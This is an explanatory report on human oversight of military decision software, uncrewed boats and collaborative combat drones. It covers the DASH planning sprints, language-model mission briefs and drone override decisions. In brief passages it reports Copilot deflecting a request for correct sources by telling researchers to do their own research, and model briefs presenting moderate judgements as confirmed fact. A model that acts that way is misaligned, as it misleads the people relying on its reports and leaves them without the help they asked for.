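|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 12 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Explanation exposes mistakes | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Explanation encourages agreement | 0.8 | 14 | 14.8 | 1.8 |

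Sensitivity is a standard measure of how well people tell good advice from bad. It is d′ = z(acceptance rate for good advice) − z(acceptance rate for bad advice), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. In the last row, sensitivity improves and total errors fall, but the operator acts on more bad advice. That could do more harm than good if rejecting good advice only delays a search while accepting bad advice means firing at a friendly aircraft. The students in the 2024 experiment also became better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to agree, although their over-reliance did not increase. Testers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

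### Disclosure, time pressure and misplaced trust

The case for disclosure is partly about responsibility. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing about future US Army command systems, cite the principle that people do not exercise meaningful human control if they press a button at a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. An operator who sees only a recommendation such as "Plan A" has little basis for judging it except the machine's past record. Without explanations, people may also rely on a machine too little. In a 2003 experiment that Baker and colleagues describe, people who received no explanation for an aid's errors sometimes came to distrust it even when it was reliable.

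Explanations slowed people's decisions in some experiments, made no difference in others and sped them up in the recent ones. Faster decisions are not necessarily a good sign, because people may treat an explanation as a reason to stop checking. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that in earlier studies fuller explanations did not make up for the accuracy lost to high time pressure or a second task. Most of the participants were students whose mistakes cost them at most part of a bonus, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a crew would behave when it believes a missile is coming.

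The stronger objection to explanations is that they can lead people to trust a wrong recommendation. An explanation drawn from the same data as the recommendation is not independent evidence. If the Patriot software had explained in 2003 why it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, it might have displayed that the object was moving like one and had not answered an IFF query. Both statements would have been accurate, but they would have made the crew more confident in the wrong label. A warning that the classification rules were too broad and the data link was missing would have given the crew a reason to hesitate.

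So when people have only a few seconds, it is probably best to show them what the machine has not taken into account and what would change its recommendation. Longer explanations can come earlier. Madison and colleagues describe the Army's "back briefs", in which subordinates explain their routes, risks and timings to a commander before a mission. A machine's operators could learn its usual reasoning and known weaknesses in the same way, then see only the plan, the forecast and any exceptions when time is short. The experiments showed explanations alongside each recommendation, so they did not test whether people would remember such a briefing under fire.

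## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: machine-made plans and the people who check them

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software that can offer its crews hundreds of plans, whereas in most of the experiments on explanations an operator chose between two. The test series is called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For each sprint, software companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools in simulated combat, and the Air Force compares the results with what people do unaided.

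| Sprint | Task for the software | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, permissible and desirable, from attack to rescue | Four companies, one military coding team, US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available for a target | Six companies, one military team, US battle managers |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Six companies, one military team, US, Canadian and British operators |
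| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | Six companies, one military team, US Air Force and Space Force crews |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action | Several companies and a mixed crew led by a Space Force officer |

A course of action is one possible way to carry out a task, specifying which units act, when, by what route and with what support. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, gives an example in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official release on the third sprint. A bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, and each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or reconnaissance.

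In the first sprint, battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the team's average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The tools generated three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate. The unaided run came first, so practice may account for part of the gain in speed.

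### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the second sprint, the software had to match each target with the best available weapon, or combination of weapons and supporting aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), when an order arrived, the tool displayed a ranked list of options, often with reasons, and the battle manager picked one.

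The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the sprints. (He has no connection with the AI model called Claude.) He told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. Ohlund's figure was only sixteen-fold, and a participant told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about ten minutes. These figures evidently measure different things, so none of them should be taken as the team's speed.

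The Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the software was about as accurate as people. A few days later, General Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

Both statements can be true. Parity means only that the software was wrong about as often as people were, and the release gave no error rate for people. It did report that about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, a batch of three plans would average about one faulty plan, and a batch of ten would average three. Software that is as accurate as people but writes far more plans therefore gives the team far more faulty ones to find.

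### When the software's world model differs from the planner's

The faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a tool that might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. The weapon is available, can reach the target and suits that kind of target. The plan is therefore sound on the data the tool used, but a planner who has seen the forecast knows that it will probably fail.

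Fuel can cause the same kind of divergence. Suppose an aircraft can fly for 120 minutes. The software allows 50 minutes to reach the target, 10 minutes there and 50 minutes to return, and accepts the plan because 110 is less than 120. But the planner knows that the crew must land with 20 minutes of fuel in reserve, so the plan is 10 minutes too long. A map of the route would look the same whether or not the software had counted the reserve. To find the fault, somebody has to check what the software counted as enough fuel.

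The human planner's assumptions can also be wrong. In the third sprint, the Air Force replaced classified weapons data with unclassified approximations, so a battle manager who remembered a missile's real range might have rejected a plan that was valid on the exercise's figures. People also overlook options outside their own field. One sergeant in the second sprint told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Software that lists both options can help correct this habit.

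Weather was missing from the third sprint's simulation too. Organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley reports that they saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model), but a tool that invents nothing can still omit relevant conditions such as cloud.

### The best tool against ordinary crews

In the third sprint, people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

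The 97% is the score of one tool from seven teams' work, while the 48% covers the people as a group. Picking the highest score after the test exaggerates how good that tool is, because luck has usually helped it come top. Suppose all seven tools produce valid plans 80% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 91% by chance alone.

Luck cannot explain most of this gap, however. If all seven tools had been no better than the people, with a true rate of 48%, the best would have averaged only about 63% in the same test. The conditions matter more. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports several caveats that Ohlund gave in an interview:

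- The company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use.
- The people had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and some forgot or misremembered them under pressure.
- The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

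An air force would buy the best tool, so that tool's score is more relevant than the average. But to learn how good it is, the buyer has to test it again on new problems, with data that nobody has cleaned by hand. A fair comparison would be with a human crew that knows the weapons involved. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

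### Three hundred plans for each problem

In the second sprint, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of these are valid, someone has to identify the 90 or so faulty solutions for each problem.

| Time to check one plan | One problem (300 plans) | All 20 problems (6,000 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
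| 30 seconds | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 2 minutes | 10 hours | 200 hours |

One person would have to check a plan every 0.6 seconds to keep pace with the software. More accurate software would not shorten the checking. At 97% validity, nine of the 300 plans are faulty, and a person would still have to read all 300 to be sure of finding them.

Of course, no commander needs 300 plans. A battle manager can start at the top of the ranked list and stop after finding enough good ones. If faults are scattered at random and 70% of plans are valid, finding three valid plans takes an average of 4.3 checks. At two minutes each, that is about nine minutes, compared with 16 minutes for a crew to write three plans itself. The team is still faster, but by a factor of about two instead of 120. (This is slightly unfair to the software, because some of the crew's three plans may be faulty as well.)

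But many of the faults probably had the same cause. Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised one tool's validity from about 70% to more than 90%. At those rates, a single mistake accounted for at least two-thirds of the tool's faulty plans. Ranking can then move such plans towards the top, because a plan that ignores the fuel reserve looks quicker than one that keeps it, and a plan that ignores cloud looks more likely to succeed. A battle manager who reads the first five plans could find the same mistake in all of them, or accept the first because the next four seem to confirm it.

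Reviewing a plan also differs from writing one. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that persuasive reasoning in coherent output can hide a weak assumption. An officer who writes a plan has to look up the weather and the fuel, and may notice a problem while doing so. A reviewer has to think to check such details, and people tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

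### Filters, and what they can miss

Another program could do the first check, comparing every plan with rules about range, fuel, weather and permitted targets before anyone sees the list. Such checks take a computer almost no time, and rules can catch many of the faults General Claude described.

How well the filter works, like a human check, depends heavily on whether it has separate data. Suppose it rejects 90% of faulty plans and 5% of valid ones. Of the 300 plans, 9 faulty and about 200 valid ones remain, so the faulty share falls from 30% to about 4%. Now suppose the filter uses the same incomplete weather data as the planning software and passes all 60 plans that share the cloud mistake. It still removes 27 of the other 30 faulty plans, but 63 remain, about 24% of the list. The crew may trust the list more than this small improvement justifies because a filter has approved it.

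A useful filter therefore needs its own sources, such as a separate weather feed and fuel tables from the people who fly the aircraft. Even then, an enemy could use decoys or false signals to give the planner and the filter the same false picture.

Language models make a separate check more important. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small models on ten mission commands, with a rule that at least one vehicle had to stay at each gate. The command "send all assets to the east gate immediately" breaks that rule. One model succeeded on every command, but others sometimes made decisions that looked reasonable but did not meet the requirements. A perfect score on only ten commands is weak evidence that a model can do without a separate check.

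A filter also cannot determine whether a plan serves the commander's purpose or is worth its risks. A person has to judge that, and needs a short list of plans that really differ. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which describes a method for generating and simulating ground combat plans, lists grouping the results as an unsolved problem. Grouping might help more than a longer ranked list, because a battle manager who found that one plan depended on a clear sky could discard every plan that shared the assumption.

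### Did the sprints measure the team?

The final demonstrations of the second sprint compared people using the tools with people working without them, and Air Force researchers recorded the operators' workload and how they worked with the software. But most of the published figures describe the software's output. The 6,000 solutions and the 97% refer to plans that the software generated, not plans that a crew had checked and approved. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A commander would need to know how good the plans were after the crews had worked on them.

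The seven-fold gain in the first sprint comes closer to measuring the team's performance, because it includes the time people took to decide with the tools. But the error rate published with it is for the "machine answers". The team's own error rate is unknown, so it may simply be making mistakes sooner. Judging the team would require the Air Force to publish how many faulty plans its crews approved, how many they caught and how long they took from receiving a problem to making a decision, with suitable comparison groups.

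The 2026 sprints were closer to real work but revealed less about accuracy. In May, the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, in which each simulation linked three tools from different companies. The first proposed actions, the second matched weapons to them and the third built courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Errors can accumulate from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 73% of the final plans (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will be free of error. The third tool may also build a detailed plan around a weapon that the second chose wrongly, which makes the original mistake harder to see.

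Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports a captain's estimate that, with the software, the crew could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. This figure describes a team's performance, but it comes from one participant after a week of practice, and the release includes no error rate. The crews also served as expert evaluators, looking for flaws in the tools' logic. That is a good way to improve software, but people looking for mistakes will probably catch more of them than people trying to win a battle.

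The July sprint again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and showed crews and developers measurements of each run as it happened. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no validity figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but the percentage of valid plans will mean less when experts disagree about which plans are valid.

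### Language models in the command post

A planning tool needs a description of the situation and a statement of what the commander wants. Staff officers have traditionally supplied both, but language models are starting to take over parts of that work. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to turn intelligence and operational data into options for commanders, and added a version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform in August. A language model used this way passes messages between documents, people and machines, and it can lose or change their content.

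The most thorough test of the first job is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The models had to write a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Another language model marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that experts had drawn up.

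The best model got 62% of the items right. Pooled across the main group of models, the briefs met 58% of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts and 33% when it had to infer the answer. They met 72% of requirements on the limits that higher command had set, but only 31% on what the commander still needed to find out.

About 60% of the failures were omissions. These are the hardest for a commander to catch, because a brief that leaves out a risk contains no false sentence to question. Each brief also made three to five errors that the experts had listed in advance, such as presenting a moderately confident judgement as confirmed fact. A data link makes the same error when it changes "suspect" to "hostile". In nine briefs, a content filter cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence without any message that it had refused, which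 was purely a failure of the channel.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so these scores do not show that the models are worse than a military staff. Expert planners also agreed only moderately when they marked the same work. The uneven pattern is more informative than the totals, and suggests that officers should spend less time checking whether a summary repeats its documents correctly and more time looking for what it has left out.

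Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, found a similar problem in disaster relief. Kumar had language models write situation reports from social media posts, then compared them with reports by humanitarian organisations. For one cyclone, the best machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the human ones. But across three disasters, machine reports contained only 5 to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day, mainly because the posts did not contain them. Machine reports also stated their date and source less often. A headquarters has much better information than social media, so these percentages will not carry over, but a machine-written summary there could also fill every heading without showing how little information supports it.

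Asking the model for its sources may not help. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told Microsoft's Copilot that some of its sources were wrong and asked for the right ones, it suggested that they do their own research.

Errors in the other direction, in turning a commander's words into a machine's task, can affect every later step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract stated and implied tasks from written orders, and warns that a mistake in this extraction makes flawed plans much more likely. If the extracted tasks are wrong, a filter that tests plans against them would approve a plan that is good for the wrong mission.

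In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), language models turned typed commands into settings for factory equipment with 90 to 98% accuracy. Most of the mistakes came from a lost minus sign. One model treated "drop" as "set", so an instruction to reduce a motor's speed by 5 became an instruction to run it at 5. The same mistake with "drop 500 feet" would send a drone flying at 3,000 feet down to 500 feet instead of 2,500.

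Closed-loop communication guards against this mistake only if the software states the result it is about to produce. Repeating "drop 500 feet" would not reveal it, but "new altitude: 500 feet" would give the operator a chance to stop the change.

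## Trials of uncrewed boats and combat aircraft, 2025-2026

A mistaken command is more dangerous when the machine is a vehicle, because the vehicle may hit something before anyone can correct the mistake. Two US Navy trials off California in the summer of 2025 went wrong in this way, when one boat moved when it should have stayed still and another kept going with something in its path. The public evidence on both trials is thin, and much of it comes from unnamed sources.

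### A towed boat that started its engine

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The best evidence of the cause is a Navy spokesperson's statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. According to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction caused the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy's statement does not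 establish that. The Navy also declined to confirm the type of vessel. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built it.

The captain presumably expected the towed boat to stay passive, but it received a command to run its engine and did so. The person or system that sent the command had not intended this result. The command got through, but the captain seems to have had no warning that the engine was about to start. Apparently, the boat's software either did not register that it was under tow or had no rule against starting the engine in that state.

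This reconstruction is an inference from the Navy's brief statement. If it is right, the surest protection is to disconnect the engine's power before attaching the towline, which works whether the stray command comes from a person or a program.

### A stalled boat in another boat's path

In July, a boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive judged from the boats' appearance that the stalled one was a Saronic Corsair and the moving one was a BlackSea GARC, a 16-foot boat that the Navy was buying in large numbers.

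The officials knew the first boat had stopped, because they were trying to find out why. It is unknown what the second boat's software had recorded. The software may have failed to detect the stalled boat, predicted that it would move on, or identified the danger too late to turn. The second boat appeared to continue on its course after the impact. That fits a failure to detect the other boat, but momentum could also explain it.

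The moving boat needed an order to stop or keep clear. Either nobody sent one, or it failed to arrive or take effect in time. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 460 metres in half a minute, so a team that diagnoses the fault first may not have time to warn the others. On the USS Gettysburg, too, someone had the right information while the weapons were still operating from the wrong picture. A concept of operations for several boats could require one person to stop the other boats as soon as one stalls, and leave the diagnosis to someone else.

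Reuters attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Its only source for this is an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The explanation is plausible because one company may build a boat and another supply the software that directs it, so the onboard systems and that software can hold different records of what the boat is doing. But it does not identify which message failed in either accident.

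Two unnamed people also said that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, after the collision. But no one has said publicly that L3Harris's software was controlling either boat. The company said it stood behind its product's safety.

### From the cockpit to the autopilot

The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will fly with crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. The Air Force wants 500 CCA ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 eventually.

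Software, rather than the fighter's pilot, steers the drone. Mission autonomy software turns a basic direction into specific manoeuvres, and separate flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, carries them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* calls the mission autonomy software the "AI pilot".

Engineers first tested the connection using the MQ-20 Avenger, an existing General Atomics drone, in place of a CCA. In October 2025 they linked it to an F-22 fighter through a software-defined radio in each aircraft, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force F-22 controls MQ-20 Avenger unmanned aircraft*. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface called Bashi to send the MQ-20 new waypoints, patrol tasks and manoeuvres, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an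 F-22 pilot*.

The F-35 demonstration did not closely resemble combat. Airforce Technology reports that the F-35 stayed on the ground while its pilot used a Bashi tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 on a three-and-a-half-hour flight. Some of the commands could travel beyond the line of sight.

The table shows how an order to patrol an area passes through such a system. The last column lists possible faults, not events from these demonstrations.

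| Stage | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit tablet | The pilot chooses a task and an area | The pilot selects the wrong drone or area |
| Fighter's added computer and radio | The system sends the order over a data link | The order arrives late or not at all |
| Drone's mission autonomy | Software chooses a route and decides when to turn | The software interprets the task differently from the pilot |
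| Drone's flight autonomy | The autopilot works the controls and engine | The autopilot has the wrong weight for the aircraft |

The tablet and the drone use a government standard for these commands, so different aircraft can work with the same software. A standard can ensure that the drone receives a "patrol" command correctly, but not that the software will fly the patrol in a way the pilot considers sensible.

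An F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A, in flight in October 2026. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the aircraft's software interpreted the pilot's directives and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test involved only one drone, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. It showed that the whole chain from the pilot's command to the drone's action could work, but the published accounts contain no count of how often the drone did what the pilot intended.

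In September 2026, Navy planners gave an MQ-20 drone a complete mission plan in advance, covering what to do and when, according to Ceder (2026). This reduces the number of messages sent during the flight, but makes it more important that the drone receives any changes to the plan.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an unarmed missile in a test. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. That rule does not cover a turn towards another aircraft, though such a turn could also kill someone.

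### The turn that the test pilot overrode

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes the first live flight using the shared autonomy software. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), was there in autumn 2025 to take over the jet if the software needed overriding. The software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area, and work out for itself which way to turn to stay there.

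The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He stepped in and commanded a heading the team had planned, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

Search does not explain what was wrong with the turn. It may have been taking the aircraft out of the area, or the instruction may have allowed it but it was unwise for another reason. Suppose a drone flying north reaches the middle of the area's northern edge, with a crewed jet on its right. Turning left or right would keep the drone inside the area. A human pilot would turn left without being told, but software that knows only the boundary has no reason to prefer left.

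The override worked because someone was watching, the team had agreed on a safe heading, and an expert was on call. A fighter pilot in combat may have none of these advantages.

### Search's case for judging surprises

Search argues that operators should expect software to surprise them and judge each surprise on its merits. Pilots have traditionally treated unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which makes sense for an autopilot that follows fixed rules. But software is given freedom to plan because it may find a good solution the operator did not think of. If operators cancel everything unfamiliar, they lose that benefit, and the Air Force might as well buy ordinary remote-controlled drones.

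Early tests of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, another uncrewed jet, provide a better example of a good surprise than his own flight, where he considered the turn inappropriate. The Valkyrie once began a series of rolls, and a test pilot, Major Ross Elder, at first thought something was wrong. The software had determined that rolling would give the drone's infrared sensors a clearer picture, according to a 2023 New York Times article quoted in techyes' *I’m flying off the wing of something that’s making its own decisions*.

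The rolls were correct for getting a clearer infrared picture, but they could still have been wrong for the team if a crewed jet had been close alongside or the drone had been short of fuel. Elder also had no message explaining the rolls. A short notice such as "rolling for infrared picture" would have shown him their purpose, though not whether the software had taken nearby aircraft into account.

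Search proposes a manual for supervising autonomous software on any aircraft, instead of separate instructions for each model. The Air Force already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and medical evacuation. His would rate tasks in three ways:

- **Difficulty for the software.** Software trained for close air support, which means attacking enemies near friendly troops, in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. People would probably find the new mission harder.
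- **Measured reliability.** Simulator runs would show how often the software handles each task correctly under given conditions. Operators would also compare those conditions, including the quality of the sensor data, with the ones they face that day.
- **The operator's attention.** A person might supervise hundreds of drones patrolling fixed areas, but only one when landing it by joystick. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy at full speed might manage one command every five minutes, so a task that needs frequent commands would get a higher risk rating.

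The manual would also set out what operators are responsible for when conditions change. Search thinks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detail. He also rejects manuals that only tell crews to "expect the unexpected", because that gives them no way to decide.

Reliability figures are a better basis for a decision than a general feeling of trust, but they can go out of date overnight. C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) gives an example of fast learning from Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary. He described a flight in an AI-controlled F-16 whose testers collected data, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software and flew again the next day. A pilot who learned the aircraft's behaviour before such an update may have wrong expectations after it. Search acknowledges that even very well-trained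 software can fail because of a bug in the latest update, so the manual would need to specify which version its figures describe.

### When another aircraft is close

In 2025, Marine Corps Colonel Derek Brannon said his service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 without the two colliding. TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* adds that in a mock dogfight between an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16, the two aircraft exchanged data throughout. The AI-flown jet's performance was therefore weak evidence of how well it would track an aircraft that sent it no data.

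In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Army Major General Cain Baker says he wants drones to fly ahead of helicopters and behave in ways that let crews "know how they're going to react". He also complains that extra tablets and radios are overloading pilots. He wants drones to share information and manoeuvre around a threat without needing the crew's input on every sighting. He compares this to the way scout helicopter crews worked: they did not call the attack helicopter behind them every two seconds, because they knew their job.

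Baker's example suggests how an aircraft can be predictable to its partners and still free to manoeuvre. The attack helicopter's crew needed to know where the scout would stay, when it would call and what it would do if threatened, but they did not need to foresee every turn it made. A drone could likewise plan its own route within limits that its human partners know, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft and no turns towards them.

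Search's call for probabilities leads to a similar result. Suppose p is the chance that a surprise is a fault, F is the loss from letting a fault continue, and C is the loss from overriding a sound manoeuvre. Overriding is better when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ (C + F).

If a missed fault is four times as bad as a needless override, the operator should override when the chance of a fault exceeds 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. That ratio might apply to a lone drone in empty airspace. If the drone is close to a crewed jet and a missed fault is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%. These ratios are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of figures. Even when the software is almost always right, the operator may do best to wait in empty airspace but override immediately in formation.

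This calculation assumes that the override is safe, but interrupting a turn could send the drone towards a different aircraft. Search's pre-planned heading was a good precaution because the team had chosen it before anyone was in a hurry.

### A jet with the wrong weight in its software

On 6 April 2026, an uncrewed YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss, but no one was hurt. After a joint review with the Air Force, the manufacturer, General Atomics, blamed an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May.

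The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft balances. An autopilot needs an accurate value for it because the same movement of the controls can raise the nose too far if the weight sits further back than expected. Suppose an aircraft weighs 3,000 kilograms without fuel and balances 5 metres from the nose. Adding 500 kilograms of fuel at 6 metres moves the balance point to (3,000 × 5 + 500 × 6) ÷ 3,500 = 5.14 metres. An autopilot that left out the fuel would underestimate the weight by 500 kilograms and place the balance point 14 centimetres too far forward. These figures are invented, as General Atomics has not published the real ones.

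In this case, the autopilot's model of the aircraft did not match the actual aircraft. Even a perfectly clear order from a pilot would not have corrected the mismatch. Someone would have had to compare the autopilot's figures with separate evidence, such as the aircraft's measured weight and fuel load, before take-off.

It is not established whether a person contributed to the error. The word "miscalculation" and the software fix both suggest a fault in the program, and Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the fault to a newly designed autopilot. But a program can also miscalculate because somebody typed in a wrong number, and engineers might then change the software to reject such entries. General Atomics' public explanation does not address that possibility.

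Unlike the Valkyrie's rolls, the miscalculation could not have been a clever solution, because the autopilot only carries out the manoeuvres that the mission software selects. Operators could therefore treat unexpected handling as a fault immediately and save their judgement for unexpected routes or tactics. They would need a display of the manoeuvre the mission software has ordered to check whether the aircraft is following it.

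### Teammate or tool

Search writes about moving from a culture of controlling such software to one of collaborating with it. Researchers have debated for decades whether a machine can be a partner in that sense.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, requires a machine to be predictable to its partners, accept direction and make its status and intentions clear, among other things. The National Academies' test is easier to pass because a system needs only to have a role and work interdependently with the other members. The Valkyrie's rolls would pass that test but fall short on predictability and clear intentions.

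Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots should be compared to teammates at all in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), arguing that robots should complement people instead of imitating them. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, makes the fullest case for treating computers as tools in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that designers should build powerful devices that people control, because computers are not people and calling them teammates obscures human responsibility for what the computers do.

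Pilots often describe drones as teammates. A Navy tactics instructor said that aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones, according to UAS Vision's *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen*. This is a reasonable goal for reliability, but it could mislead pilots about what the drone will understand. *Search* points out that people can rely on a human wingman, but not on software, to assume what any reasonable person would. Software may also fail for reasons that would never affect a trained pilot, such as an area with an unfamiliar shape.

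Search's position is less clear-cut than his talk of collaboration suggests. He compares his role to a dog handler's and describes the manual as a guide to supervising systems, not leading people. He wants the kind of reliability tables that a buyer would expect from the maker of a tool.

Seeing the drone as a tool or as a teammate leads to different decisions. Someone who thinks of it as a tool will see an unexpected turn as a defect, while someone who thinks of it as a teammate may assume it had a good reason. Either assumption could be wrong. Planning for the drone as a team member is more useful. This means listing what it must know and report, while holding people responsible for its behaviour and trusting it only on tasks where it has been reliable. Klein and colleagues' conditions are worth requiring of a drone under either view.

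### What Emerald Flag was to test

Most of the evidence for these teams still comes from simulators and small trials. C4ISRNET reports that Kendall told a Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies roundtable that, in simulations, pilots with CCAs were soundly beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. He gave no figures, and a simulator can reveal a misunderstanding only if its designers have modelled the conditions that cause it. In July 2026 the Air Force ran a more realistic exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Operational testers watched a military unit fly the drones with crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

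Emerald Flag, in Florida in December 2026, was to be the first large exercise for the two CCA designs. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, said the drones would join older and newer fighters in a simulated offensive. Crews would try the full sequence of steps with a CCA in live flight for the first time.

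Bartlett wanted to learn whether the radio worked and whether the button for designating a target did what the pilot expected. He also hoped that small exercises like this would build trust. The drones had just arrived when Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December, and no results were public.

Air Force officials have said being able to review these drones' flights in detail will be key to putting them into service, according to Aerospace America. Reviewers could use the recordings from Emerald Flag to count how many manoeuvres surprised a pilot, how many of those the pilot overrode, and how many proved sound. Kendall worries the Air Force will treat early setbacks as a reason to retreat. Publishing the counts would help others judge whether a setback came from a bad idea, a software fault or a pilot who did not know what the drone was trying to do.

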